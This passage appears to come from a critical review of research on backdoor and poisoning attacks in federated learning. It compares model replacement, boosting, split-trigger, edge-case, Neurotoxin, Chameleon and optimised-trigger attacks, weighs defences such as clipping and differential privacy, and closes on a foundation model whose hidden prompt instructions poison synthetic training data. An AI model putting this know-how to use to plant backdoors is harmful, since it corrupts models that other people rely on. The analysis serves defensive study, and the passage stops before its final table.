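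How long a backdoor lasted also depended on when it was planted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the "pasta from Astoria is delicious" backdoor at different points in a training run of 10,000 rounds. Backdoors from the very early rounds soon disappeared, whereas those from after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Honest updates mostly cancel each other out late in training, so they disturb the weights that encode the backdoor less.

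An attacker can't choose when the server will select a client, but this may not matter much in a run of 10,000 rounds. A compromised client selected once, in a random round, has a 90% chance of being selected after round 1,000. In a run of only 500 rounds, which Avent and colleagues give as the low end of the typical range, the model might spend a much larger part of training in the early phase, when backdoors fade quickly.

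### The boosted attack and continuous participation

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) gave their attacker a narrower goal, which was to make the model misclassify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The picture came from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing and footwear. Because the attack targets a single chosen input and no general feature triggers the error, it is not quite a backdoor in the usual sense.

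The main experiments used ten clients with similar data, one of them malicious, and all ten trained in every round. The malicious client trained on an image of a sandal with the wrong label, then multiplied the resulting change to the model by ten to make up for averaging. After three rounds, the shared model misclassified the sandal with high confidence but still classified other images well. Without the multiplication, even 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal in the client's training data had no effect.

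This method, which the paper calls boosting, resembles model replacement. But while model replacement scales up everything the compromised client has learned, including the main task, boosting scales up only the part aimed at the target. It worked from the first few rounds of training, so the attacker didn't need a nearly finished model. However, when the attacker aimed at ten images instead of one, the basic version of the attack also reduced the model's general accuracy.

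Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that boosting makes the model forget the target quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round. In Bhagoji and colleagues' main experiments, the malicious client did take part in every round. But an appendix to their paper describes a test in which the server chose ten of 100 clients at random each round. One client was malicious, so it would have taken part in about five rounds if training ran for the maximum of 50. Bhagoji and colleagues report that the model did not make the targeted misclassification after some rounds in which only honest clients had trained, but did make it at the end of training.

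The attack succeeded without constant participation, so the objection is too strong as worded. The attack still has a real weakness, because honest training could remove its effect between the attacker's turns. Whether the effect is present at the end may then depend on when the server last chose the malicious client. In this set-up, that client had only a 41% chance of taking part in at least one of the last five rounds, so the success may have involved some luck.

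Bhagoji and colleagues in turn criticize model replacement as ineffective before the model has converged. The timing experiment on Reddit partly supports this, since early backdoors could enter the model but soon faded. Boosting can begin at once but needs the attacker to participate fairly regularly, while model replacement can work with a single round if that round comes late enough in training.

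### A trigger split among several clients

An attacker who controls several clients can also split the trigger among them, which Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) called a distributed backdoor attack. In *DBA*, they divided a pixel pattern into four parts and gave one to each of four compromised clients. Each client trained on images that contained only its part of the pattern, labelled with the attacker's chosen class. In test images, the whole pattern activated the backdoor more reliably than any single part did, even though no client had trained on the whole pattern.

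The experiments on three image datasets simulated 100 clients, with ten participating in each round. Others used loan records, with three attackers and 51 clients that each represented a US state. Attack success was measured only on test inputs from outside the target class, so a failed attack would score close to zero.

In one version of the attack, which used unscaled updates over many rounds, all four attackers took part in every round and the server filled the other six places with random honest clients. The attackers made up 4% of the population but 40% of the participants in each round. If the server had chosen all ten clients at random, the four would have appeared together about once in 18,700 rounds.

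Xie and colleagues fixed the attackers' participation so that random selection wouldn't obscure the comparison between a split trigger and a whole one. This was sensible for that comparison, but the result doesn't show that four compromised clients in a hundred could carry out the attack in practice. The attack failed in a later re-test with random selection, discussed below.

In the other version, called single-shot, each attacker sent only one scaled update. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the four attackers sent theirs in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. For comparison, one attacker with the whole trigger sent a scaled update in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the split trigger still had a success rate of 89%, against 21% for the whole trigger.

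The split trigger was used in four attacks and the whole trigger in only one, which may account for some of the gap. Xie and colleagues therefore ran further comparisons in which the attacker with the whole trigger also attacked four times. When they cut the share of poisoned examples in each of that attacker's training batches to about a quarter, the split trigger did better on the digits and loans but worse on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset. When they instead cut the amount of data behind each update to a quarter, the split trigger lasted longer on all three image datasets. Splitting the trigger seems to help in some settings, but less generally than the headline figures suggest.

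They also varied the gap between the four scaled updates. If all four arrived in the same round, the combined change was so large that the model failed at its main task. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, gaps of one to 50 rounds made little difference. On the digit and loan datasets, the earlier parts of the trigger faded if the gaps were too long. In a population of 100, where the server chooses each client about every ten rounds, an attacker could often keep the gaps within 50 rounds. With only a few compromised phones among millions, the gaps would usually be far longer than any the researchers tested.

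For the image tasks, Xie and colleagues started the attack only after the model's accuracy had levelled off. When the unscaled attack began at the start of training, the model had trouble learning its main task.

### Rare inputs as the target

If honest training erases backdoors, an attacker would do well to choose inputs that honest clients hardly ever see. *Attack of the Tails* presents an attack built on this idea. An edge-case input, in the paper's terms, is one that could plausibly occur but has a very low probability under the clients' data. The attacks covered five tasks:

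- photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, labelled as trucks
- sevens from old Swedish church records, labelled as ones
- people in traditional Cretan costume, with an unrelated label
- tweets that praise the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled as negative
- sentences about Athens, completed with an unflattering word

The standard datasets for these tasks did not contain the rare examples, and in the main experiments only the attacker had them. An attacker took part in one round out of ten. Unlike in the earlier studies, data poisoning could succeed without scaling the update if the compromised client's training data contained enough of the rare examples. So the earlier failures of data poisoning were partly due to the choice of trigger. An unscaled update is still weak, but its effect can build up if honest clients do little to undo it.

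The researchers tested whether rarity mattered by giving honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels. The attack weakened in all five tasks as honest clients received a larger share, but it remained fairly strong when they held half of the examples. This is more direct evidence than Bagdasaryan and colleagues had for their similar explanation of why some backdoors last.

Other experiments varied how often the attacker took part. Fixed schedules ranged from every round to one round in 100, and in the random-sampling experiments between 0.5% and 5% of all clients were compromised. In the CIFAR-10 setting, which had 200 clients and ten per round, 0.5% would be a single client, chosen about once every 20 rounds. Less frequent attacks took longer to work, but the backdoor still gradually entered the model if training went on long enough, so the attacker had to take part repeatedly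 but not in every round.

To match the main schedule of one round in ten under random selection, an attacker would need about two of the 200 clients in the CIFAR-10 task, or 11 of the 3,383 in the digit task. The number for Reddit is uncertain because the paper's main text gives 100 clients per round and its appendix gives ten. The attacker would need about 80 of the 80,000 clients in the first case and 800 in the second.

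All five tasks started from models that had already learned a lot. The CIFAR-10 model began at about 78% accuracy and the digit model at 88%. Starting from such models would have helped the attacker for the same reason that late attacks lasted longer on Reddit.

*Attack of the Tails* also includes a mathematical argument that backdoors need not require large changes to a model. Suppose that small changes to some rare inputs, each of size less than $\varepsilon$, are enough to make a network give the attacker's chosen answers. Under certain conditions on the network, the attacker can then get the same answers for the unchanged inputs by altering the weights $W_l$ of a single layer to new weights $W_l'$, with

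$$\lVert W_l - W_l' \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l},$$

and leave the network's other answers in the data as they were. Here $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of rare inputs, and $\rho_l$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations, which measures how distinctly the layer represents the different inputs. If $\rho_l$ is large, a backdoored model may lie close to the current one, within reach even of clipped updates. The theorem only shows that such a model exists. It doesn't show that a client could steer federated training to it, or how many rounds that would take.

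### What the simulations gave the attacker

The table compares the conditions in these experiments. Where it says "by design", the researchers decided that a compromised client would take part.

| Experiment | Clients (per round) | When compromised clients took part | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement, single-shot | 100 (10) and 83,293 (100) | One round, by design | Any, but lasted longest late |
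| Model replacement, repeated | 100 (10) and 83,293 (100) | When chosen at random | Not varied |
| Boosted attack, main test | 10 (10) | Every round, by design | From the start |
| Boosted attack, larger test | 100 (10) | When chosen at random | From the start |
| Distributed attack, unscaled, on images | 100 (10) | All four in every round, by design | After convergence |
| Distributed attack, scaled, on images | 100 (10) | Four set rounds, by design | Late |
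| Edge-case attack, main tests | 200 (10) up to 80,000 | Every tenth round, by design | From pre-trained models |

Fixing the schedule is reasonable, since a researcher might otherwise wait hundreds of rounds for the attacker's turn. The results are misleading only if readers assume that an attacker would need the same number of compromised clients in a large system as in the simulation.

The main results for model replacement also assumed that the server did not limit the size of updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested such a limit in a word-prediction experiment with 1,000 clients per round. The server clipped each update and added a little random noise to the average. The attack then remained effective only if at least 50 of the clients in the round (5%) were compromised. Tighter clipping or more noise could stop the attack, but made the model worse at its main task.

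An attacker would need to control about 5% of the population to have an average of 50 compromised clients in a round of 1,000. Among the Reddit users, that would be roughly 4,200 clients instead of eight. The comparison isn't exact, because the clipped experiment measured backdoor accuracy after one round and the unclipped one averaged it over 100. Still, it suggests that the small numbers in the paper's introduction depend heavily on the absence of clipping.

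The edge-case attack did better against clipping. With bounds of 2 for the image and digit tasks and 1.5 for the tweets, clipping slowed data poisoning but didn't stop it when the attacker took part often. The small rounds also helped the attacker, since averaging over ten or 30 clients dilutes a clipped update far less than averaging over 1,000. The experiment shows that some backdoors can get past clipping through repetition. Large rounds and rare selection should hinder this kind of attack most.

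The single-shot attack planted a backdoor on an undefended server with one poisoned update, which contradicts the strongest version of Li and colleagues' claim that attacks through clients *require* continuous compromise. Nguyen and colleagues consider single-shot attacks preferable in large systems because each client has little chance of taking part, though they note that the early ones work only when the model is close to convergence.

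The result doesn't show whether such a backdoor would last until training ends. The single-shot experiments followed the model for 95 rounds after the attack, and its backdoor accuracy gradually declined over that time. Even the shortest training run that Avent and colleagues describe as typical for phones is more than five times as long.

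## Experiments on how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker stops

Later researchers followed backdoors for much longer than 95 rounds after the last poisoned update, and several designed attacks to make the backdoors last. Some of these backdoors still worked 900 rounds after that update. In most of the experiments, though, the attacker had first poisoned tens or hundreds of rounds.

### Why honest training erases a backdoor

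When a neural network stops seeing data for one task and learns another, it tends to lose the ability to perform the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A backdoor is a task whose training data disappear when the attacker leaves. Honest clients aren't trying to remove the backdoor, but their training changes the weights it depends on.

A standard approximation shows what determines how fast this happens. Let $L_b(w)$ measure how badly a model with weights $w$ performs the backdoor task, and let $d$ be the total change that honest clients make to the weights after the attack. For small $d$,

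$$L_b(w+d) \approx L_b(w) + \nabla L_b(w)\cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d .$$

The gradient $\nabla L_b(w)$ is the direction in which the backdoor weakens fastest, and the Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply $L_b$ curves around $w$. A backdoor should therefore last longer if honest clients make only small changes, if they rarely change the weights it depends on, or if $L_b$ is fairly flat around the backdoored model.

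Honest clients' updates are smallest once the model has converged. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared backdoors planted before and after convergence. On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of German traffic signs, backdoors planted before convergence worked less well and faded more. This agrees with the timing experiment on Reddit.

Backdoors with rare triggers also fade more slowly, as the edge-case attacks showed. *Chameleon* tested which of the honest clients' images affect how long a backdoor lasts. An attacker replaced the shared model at round 3,000 with one that labelled cars in front of striped walls as birds. When the researchers then removed other cars from the honest clients' data, the backdoor lasted much longer. Removing birds made it fade sooner, and removing any other class made little difference.

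Ordinary cars look much like the poisoned ones but carry the correct label, so training on them pushes the model back towards labelling the striped-wall cars as "car". Birds have the opposite effect because the backdoored model treats the poisoned cars as similar to birds, and each bird picture from an honest client reinforces what the model has learned about that class. Honest clients can therefore help preserve a backdoor without holding any poisoned data. This is the most direct evidence on the mechanism, but it comes from a single backdoor on one dataset.

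In the same experiment, a backdoor faded faster when poisoned images made up more of the attacker's training data. The model overfitted to the poisoned images and did not learn to tell them apart from ordinary cars, so honest clients' training on cars quickly undid the backdoor.

### Neurotoxin and the weights that honest clients seldom change

*Neurotoxin* was the first major attempt to make backdoors in federated learning durable. It relies on the observation that most of the change in a round of honest training is in a small share of the weights. The attacker uses the previous round to estimate which weights these are and keeps the backdoor out of them, so honest clients are less likely to overwrite it.

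The main experiments trained a word-prediction model on Reddit posts with 8,000 simulated devices, ten per round. The server clipped all updates. One compromised device took part in every attacked round. Each cell in the table gives the lifespans at a 50% threshold for three sets of trigger phrases, in the same order.

| Attacked rounds | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
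| 40 | 11, 17, 18 | 67, 70, 54 |
| 60 | 18, 25, 63 | 110, 105, 147 |
| 80 | 44, 78, 124 | 197, 123, 235 |
| 100 | 55, 108, 159 | 235, 173, 173 |

After 40 rounds of attack, Neurotoxin's backdoors lasted three to six times as long as ordinary ones. But an ordinary attack that ran for 80 rounds produced backdoors that lasted about as long as those from a 40-round Neurotoxin attack. With 100 rounds of attack, Neurotoxin made almost no difference to how long backdoors using the third set of triggers lasted.

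Neurotoxin's backdoor seems to last longer partly because the loss is flatter. On CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin reduced the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which measures the steepest curvature, from 899 to 210, and the backdoor's lifespan rose from 116 to 405 rounds.

*Neurotoxin* assumes that the attacker controls less than 1% of devices, but its experiments place one of those devices in every attacked round. If the server chose devices at random and 80 of the 8,000 (1%) were compromised, only about 9.6% of rounds would include one, and the attacker would need about 420 rounds to poison 40 of them. The attacker would need 800 compromised devices, or 10%, to average one per round. The paper also measures the attacker's strength as the share of all updates that are poisoned. That share is only 0.2% (40 of 22,000), but it is a poor guide to how many devices the attacker would have to compromise.

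Gaps between poisoned rounds also shorten the backdoor's lifespan. When the attacker took part in only every other round of an 80-round window, the lifespan for the second set of triggers fell from 70 to 51 rounds with Neurotoxin and from 17 to 11 with the ordinary attack. If the attacker controlled 1% of devices and participants were selected at random, the gaps would average about ten rounds.

The researchers also tried 100 devices per round, still with one compromised. After 150 rounds of attack, lifespans were 56 rounds for the ordinary attack and 154 for Neurotoxin. With ten devices per round, the same triggers had longer lifespans, 108 and 173 rounds, after only 100 rounds of attack. One would expect this if averaging over 100 devices dilutes each poisoned update ten times as much.

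Backdoors lasted far longer on some tasks than on Reddit. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, the ordinary attack's backdoor had a lifespan of 943 rounds after 200 rounds of attack, and Neurotoxin raised this to 1,723. The paper suggests that each honest client had fewer images related to the backdoor, so honest updates were less likely to erase it. In a digit-recognition task with a rare handwriting style as the trigger, Neurotoxin's backdoor stayed above the threshold for thousands of rounds. The task and trigger can evidently affect how long a backdoor lasts more than the attack method does.

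### Chameleon and the full-combination attack

*Chameleon* applies its finding about cars and birds by having the attacker train the model to represent poisoned images internally as similar to the target class and unlike their true class. In principle, later honest training on the true class then conflicts less with the backdoor, and training on the target class supports it.

The experiments simulated 100 clients, ten of which participated in each round, and the server again clipped updates. The attacker began at round 1,800 and controlled one participating client in every attacked round. The lifespans below use a threshold of 50%.

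| Images that trigger the backdoor | Attacked rounds | Chameleon | Best of three earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in front of striped walls | 230 | 1,106 | 283 |
| Cars with racing stripes | 230 | 264 | 70 |
| Bicycles on a black background | 150 | 661 | 229 |

The racing stripes vary more in colour and position than the striped walls, and *Chameleon* suggests that this makes it harder for the model to learn a compact, lasting representation of them. In the bicycle test, Neurotoxin's lifespan was 112 rounds, compared with 133 for the ordinary attack, so its advantage on Reddit does not carry over to every task.

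Larger models do not always keep backdoors longer. *Neurotoxin* found that backdoors faded more slowly in a 120-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 than in a smaller network. But in *Chameleon*'s striped-wall test, backdoors faded faster in a deeper image network. At a threshold of 40%, the ordinary attack's lifespan dropped from 215 rounds to 13, Neurotoxin's from 221 to 7, and Chameleon's from 1,120 to 567.

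Chameleon's attackers needed a lot of access to get these results. If clients were chosen at random each round, a single compromised client among 100 would take about 2,300 rounds to send 230 updates. An attacker with ten of the 100 clients would average one per round, but would still have none in about a third of rounds.

Liu and colleagues used far fewer attacked rounds. Their full-combination attack extends the distributed attack of Xie and colleagues, which gives each compromised client one of the trigger's four parts. The extended attack gives each client a different combination of one, two or three parts. There are $4 + 6 + 4 = 14$ combinations, so the attack needs 14 compromised clients out of 100. Each sends one scaled-up update in a set round, after the model has converged. Liu and colleagues measured the success rate 120 rounds after the attack.

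| Dataset | Full-combination attack | Distributed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| German traffic signs | 57.8% | 1.0% |

All three rates for the full-combination attack are above 50%, so its lifespans at that threshold were at least 120 rounds. They may have been much longer, so they can't be compared with Chameleon's. The server's learning rate was only 0.1, which may also have slowed the forgetting.

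The distributed attack used four clients and four attacked rounds, so the full-combination attack had an advantage even though the total amount of poison was about the same. Liu and colleagues tested this by spreading the distributed attack's poison over 14 rounds, which alone made the backdoor last longer. Using 14 clients instead of four for those 14 rounds had no clear effect. Part of the improvement comes from attacking in more rounds and part from the richer set of triggers.

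No client in this attack has to take part twice, so it is a good test of whether an attacker needs continuous control of clients. But if the server chose clients at random, the attacker would wait about 31 rounds on average for all 14 to take part. With 14 specific phones among ten million and 1,000 chosen per round, the average wait would exceed 30,000 rounds. An attacker with 1,000 phones could use whichever one the server chose next and would need only about 150 rounds for 14 appearances. The attacker would still have to keep control of the phones throughout and scale each update enough to survive averaging over 1,000 clients.

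### Longer-lasting attacks with optimised triggers

Several newer attacks adjust the trigger during training, whereas earlier attackers usually fixed a pattern in advance and taught the model to respond to it. Fixed triggers lose their effect quickly once the attacker can no longer act, so *A3FL* (2023) adapts the pattern to the way the shared model changes.

*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) optimises the trigger and, much like Chameleon, makes triggered images resemble the target class inside the model. The experiment simulated 100 clients, three of them compromised, and the server chose ten at random each round. The compromised clients could send poisoned updates only between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, and honest training then continued until round 3,000. SPA's success rate stayed above 90% for those last 900 rounds. A3FL lasted about as long, while the other attacks faded quickly.

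The run ended there, so SPA's full lifespan is unknown. Its schedule was more realistic than those of Neurotoxin and Chameleon. The three clients would have sent about 30 updates, and only about 27% of rounds in the window would have included at least one of them.

In another test, the attacker controlled a single client during that window, and the server would choose it about ten times. On CIFAR-10 without defences, the success rate at the end of the window was 67% for the ordinary attack, 64% for Neurotoxin and 49% for Chameleon, compared with 99% for A3FL and almost 100% for SPA. Neurotoxin and Chameleon, the two earlier durability methods, therefore had no advantage over the ordinary attack when the attacker appeared only occasionally. On traffic signs, however, every method exceeded 96%, including the ordinary attack.

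Zhu and colleagues also had a single client attack for ten consecutive rounds and then stop, a much shorter attack than the hundreds of rounds in Chameleon's tests. The backdoor persisted whether the ten rounds came at the end of the window or at the start, when another 990 rounds of honest training followed.

Some of SPA's lasting success may come from a weakness that the model would have had anyway. Even an honestly trained image model makes mistakes if someone adds carefully chosen noise to a picture, and SPA optimises its trigger by searching for noise of this kind. Zhu and colleagues describe this as exploiting a "natural backdoor" in the shared model. When they removed the trigger optimisation but kept the rest of the method, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from almost 100% to 68%, about the same as for the ordinary attack. Testing the optimised trigger on an unpoisoned model would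 show how much the compromised clients contributed.

In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker even less access. Only one client was compromised. The server chose 10% of clients per round and the attack window lasted 50 rounds, so that client would take part about five times. They report success rates of 70% to 100% in most settings, and long-lasting backdoors. The same doubt applies, because the attacker again optimises the trigger, here against several simulations of how other clients might train.

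Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their attackers much more time in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. Their method, EDBA, repeatedly adjusts the trigger to maximize the difference between the model's outputs for the triggered and clean versions of an image. This is meant to separate the backdoor from the main task, so that honest training on the main task has little effect on the backdoor.

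In the durability test, 200 clients trained a CIFAR-10 model, with ten chosen per round. The researchers removed the attackers after the first 400 rounds. The backdoor then remained stable for more than 1,000 rounds, while Neurotoxin's gradually declined. Wang and colleagues don't report what share of clients was compromised in this test. In their other tests with random selection, the share ranged from 5% to 25%, which would mean about 160 to 380 poisoned rounds out of the 400.

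One of their text experiments needed much less participation from a compromised client. The client took part in every tenth round for the first 100 rounds, about ten times in total, and the backdoor persisted after it left. The attackers used rare words as triggers, so training on honest clients' data would probably have changed the weights involved very little.

Attackers may also be able to exploit the training algorithm. *Mind the Cost of Scaffold!* (2025) studies Scaffold, an alternative to FedAvg that sends clients a correction term to keep their training consistent. The attacker tampers with this term so that honest clients reinforce the backdoor. The backdoor remained effective for more than 60 rounds after the attack, up to three times as long as with earlier methods.

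### How the threshold changes the result

Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *STAIN-FL*, tested a backdoor in a model that detects crimes and accidents in surveillance video. The attacker wanted the model to classify these events as normal when the scene was dark. Four organisations trained the model, and all four took part in every round. One of them, which held 38% of the clients' videos, was compromised. The attack began at round 50 and lasted about 30 rounds, and the researchers tracked the model for another 919 rounds after it ended. They compared continuous poisoning during the attack with sparse poisoning, in which the compromised client attacked only intermittently.

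The success rate stayed above 50%, the usual standard for a lasting backdoor, in only one to ten of the later rounds, depending on the settings. It was above 25% in about 270 to 390 of them, so the backdoor lasted much longer by this lower standard.

The paper's abstract reports that the success rate of sparse backdoors remained above 25% for an average of 336 rounds under FedAvg, but this counts every round above 25%, including isolated ones. The paper also measures how long the success rate took to settle below 25%, which under FedAvg averaged 120 rounds for sparse attacks and 82 for continuous ones. Under FedProx, another aggregation method, continuous attacks took slightly longer to settle than sparse ones, so it is not clear that sparse poisoning generally lasts longer.

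The low threshold also makes it harder to separate the backdoor's effect from ordinary error. The success rate here is the share of dark videos of real incidents that the model classifies as normal, and a model without a backdoor would misclassify some of these too, which could account for part of the long tail between 20% and 30%.

### Whether durability removes the need for continuous compromise

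If a backdoor can survive without the attacker, the attacker no longer seems to need continuous control. The table shows how much access the attackers had before they stopped.

| Experiment | Clients (per round) | Compromised clients | Length of attack | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neurotoxin*, Reddit | 8,000 (10) | One in each attacked round | 40 rounds | Above 50% for 54 to 70 rounds |
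| *Chameleon* | 100 (10) | One in each attacked round | 150 or 230 rounds | Above 50% for 264 to 1,106 rounds |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 (10) | 14 (14%) | 14 rounds | 58% to 99.5% after 120 rounds |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 (10) | 3 (3%), chosen at random | About 27 rounds in a window of 100 | Above 90% for 900 rounds |
| Wang and colleagues, images | 200 (10) | Share not given | Up to 400 rounds | Stable for over 1,000 rounds |
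| Kaur and colleagues | 4 (4) | 1 (25%) | About 30 rounds | Above 50% for 1 to 10 rounds |

These results are strong evidence that an attacker does not have to keep sending poisoned updates until training ends. They are much weaker evidence that brief access is enough, because most of the attackers first had tens or hundreds of poisoned rounds. Durability shortened the time they needed to control clients but did not eliminate it. The main exceptions are the tests in which one client took part five or ten times.

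Those exceptions depend heavily on the size of the simulation. In the test by Qin and colleagues, the compromised client had about a 99.5% chance of being chosen at least once in the 50-round window. If 1,000 phones were chosen per round from ten million, a single compromised phone would have about a 0.5% chance over the same number of rounds.

Larger rounds also increase the number of unscaled updates an attacker needs. In the single-client test by Zhu and colleagues, the attacker sent about ten updates, each making up a tenth of its round's average. If 1,000 clients took part per round, an attacker would need about 1,000 unscaled updates to contribute the same total weight. With 1,000 compromised phones among ten million, this would take about 10,000 rounds, the upper end of a typical training run, and the backdoor could fade between the attacker's updates. Scaling up the updates would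 reduce the number needed, though any clipping would limit this.

Durability is most useful to an attacker who loses access shortly before training ends. A backdoor that lasts 70 rounds reaches the finished model only if the attack stops within the last 70 rounds, while one that lasts 900 rounds lets the attacker stop much earlier. In a run of 10,000 rounds, however, even an attacker with the longer-lasting backdoor would have to be active in the final tenth of training or plant one that lasts longer than these experiments have measured.

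## Experiments on how many clients must be compromised

The durability experiments fixed the number of compromised clients and measured how long the backdoor survived. Other studies bear on how many clients the attacker needs, with results ranging from one in 100 to 510 in 1,000. Most of this variation comes from the attack method, the trigger and the honest clients' data, and little comes from the size of the population.

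### Sevens in 30 people's handwriting

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* compared an attacker that controlled more clients with one that controlled fewer, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each person was one client with about 100 images, and 30 clients trained per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify sevens as ones, but only those written by 30 particular people, about 300 images in all.

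Unlike in most earlier experiments, honest clients could hold the same sevens with correct labels, so ordinary training worked directly against the backdoor. This assumption is more realistic for any trigger that people encounter in everyday use.

The attacker used model replacement and controlled either 3.3% of the clients (about 112), an average of one compromised client per round, or 0.33% (about 11), an average of one every ten rounds. Success depended largely on this share, and the researchers concluded that the attack degrades when the attacker controls less than 1% of clients.

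Both attackers performed similarly on a fixed schedule and with random selection, though the fixed schedule was slightly more effective. Regular spacing by itself therefore seems to give an attacker little advantage. Results from a fixed schedule are misleading mainly when the attacker participates far more often than its share of the clients would allow, as it did in the distributed attack.

The 1% figure is imprecise because the main comparison tested only two shares of compromised clients, ten times apart. It also depends on the number of clients per round. With 1,000 clients per round instead of 30, an attacker with 0.03% of the population would appear as often as one with 1% does here. Among ten million phones, that is 3,000 instead of 100,000. Larger rounds therefore help an unclipped model-replacement attack, but the 1% figure should carry over better to clipped or unscaled attacks.

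The number of clients needed also depends on how much the attacker wants to change. The researchers varied the number of people whose sevens the attacker wanted the model to misread from 10 to 50, and the attack became harder as that number grew. They say this is because the model has to learn more exceptions without losing accuracy on its main task, and because more honest clients hold images that correct it.

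### Clipping and noise

The same study tested norm clipping against an attacker who was present in every round, which corresponds to the 3.3% share. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task. A bound of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the model as well weakened the backdoor further, again at little cost. (The text gives 0.025 as the variance of this noise and a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation. The noise would be about six times larger in the first case, which matters to anyone repeating the experiment.)

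The attacker in these tests knew the bound and kept its updates within it. The researchers warn that their attack may not be the best one under a bound, particularly for an attacker who expects to take part several times. *Attack of the Tails* later supported this warning. Even a tighter bound of 2 only slowed its attack on digits when the attacker took part often. That attack targeted sevens that honest clients did not hold. The models and schedules also differed, but the comparison suggests that a bound that works against one backdoor may fail against another that honest training does not correct.

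Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated the tests of these defences on the same kind of digits, with 2,400 clients, 24 of them per round, and one attacker. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Clipping reduced this to 37%, and clipping with a little noise reduced it to 16%. Clipping alone helped much less than they report for the original study, where a bound of 3 reduced the success rate from 89% to 5%.

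That one attacker was probably included in training rounds by design. If the server had chosen clients at random, one client among 2,400 would have trained about once every 100 rounds, and a success rate of 88% would be hard to reconcile with the weak results of the 0.33% attacker. If the attacker was included by design, the figures describe an attacker with about 4% of the clients in a round rather than 0.04% of the population.

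Naseri and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which adds enough noise to hide individual contributions. The attack success rate fell to 6% when the server clipped the updates and added the noise, and to 10% when each client added noise during its own training. Both methods reduced accuracy by only a limited amount. But the client-side method relies on the attacker's client adding noise too, and the attack could become stronger if only the honest clients did so. An attacker who controls the training procedure has no reason to add noise, so the server-side result is more useful.

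### Triggers in many pieces

Some attacks need a minimum number of compromised clients by design. The distributed attack needs one for each part of the trigger, and the full-combination attack needs one for each combination of parts. Feng, Lai and colleagues argued in *SADBA* (2025) that such attacks mainly suit small federations, because in large ones the attacker would have to control exponentially more clients.

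The exponential growth comes from the number of trigger parts. A trigger with $k$ parts has $2^k$ combinations. Leaving out the empty one and the complete trigger, the full-combination attack needs

$$2^k - 2$$

clients, so four parts require 14 clients and nine parts require 510. The distributed attack needs only $k$. The table shows what share of the population these numbers represent.

| Attack | Trigger parts | Clients needed | Of 100 clients | Of 400 clients | Of 1,000 clients |
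|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | 4 | 4 | 4% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Distributed | 9 | 9 | 9% | 2.25% | 0.9% |
| Full-combination | 4 | 14 | 14% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Full-combination | 9 | 510 | Impossible | Impossible | 51% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so for a given trigger the attacker needs the same number of clients in a federation of any size, and therefore a smaller share of a larger one. The argument thus also assumes that larger federations require triggers with more parts.

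Feng and colleagues support this premise with a 400-client experiment on CIFAR-10, in which attacks generally did better when their triggers had more parts. Using more parts also meant compromising more clients, and they attribute the improvement to this. If that is right, the extra clients may matter more than the complexity of the trigger.

Their own attack, SADBA, spreads the combinations evenly over however many clients the attacker controls, and chooses where to place the trigger and which images to poison. Each compromised client attacks in only one round. In the 400-client test, SADBA with a nine-part trigger still had a success rate of roughly 80% fifty rounds after the poisoning. With a four-part trigger, SADBA and the full-combination attack both had success rates of around 40%, and the distributed attack had a rate of about 20%.

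The attacks that reached these success rates also badly damaged the model. Main-task accuracy stayed below 45% for every attack in this test, and for nine-part SADBA it was only about 20%, when guessing would give 10%. The result shows that a backdoor can persist in a badly damaged model, but this is much less worrying than a backdoor in a model that otherwise works, because an operator would be unlikely to release the damaged one.

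It is also unclear how few clients SADBA needs. A table in the paper lists a minimum of one client for any trigger, but the description of the method sets the minimum at the number the distributed attack needs, which is nine for a nine-part trigger. The advertised reduction of 98.2% corresponds to going from 510 clients to nine.

A large population also hinders these attacks because the attacker has to wait for each compromised client to be selected. If ten clients train per round, a four-part full-combination attack needs an average of about 31 rounds for all 14 of its clients to participate when the population is 100, 129 rounds when it is 400, and 324 when it is 1,000. The first parts of the trigger may have faded by the time the last one is added.

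*DarkFed*, another attack paper, also argues that academic attacks rely on compromising an impractically high proportion of real clients. It proposes adding simulated clients that have no real training data. An attacker who can register such clients might control a high share of the population without compromising many devices, though this depends on how the server admits clients.

### A direct test of the claim

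*Vulnerabilities of Foundation Model Integrated Federated Learning Under Adversarial Threats* (Wu, Li and Wang, 2024) compares a classic attack through compromised clients with one that needs none. Its results are the main experimental support for the claim about continuous compromise in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, a later version of the same paper.

The rival attack works only when the server uses a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4) to produce synthetic training data. The server trains the initial shared model on these data and trains it on them again after each round, partly to match the combined predictions of the clients' models, a process called knowledge distillation. The attacker hides instructions in the foundation model's prompt so that 20% of the synthetic examples outside the target class carry a trigger and the wrong label. All the clients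 are honest, and the backdoor enters the shared model through the server's training on these examples.

The table gives attack success rates for the main image experiments. The first four rows are for the cross-device setting and the last four are for the cross-silo setting.

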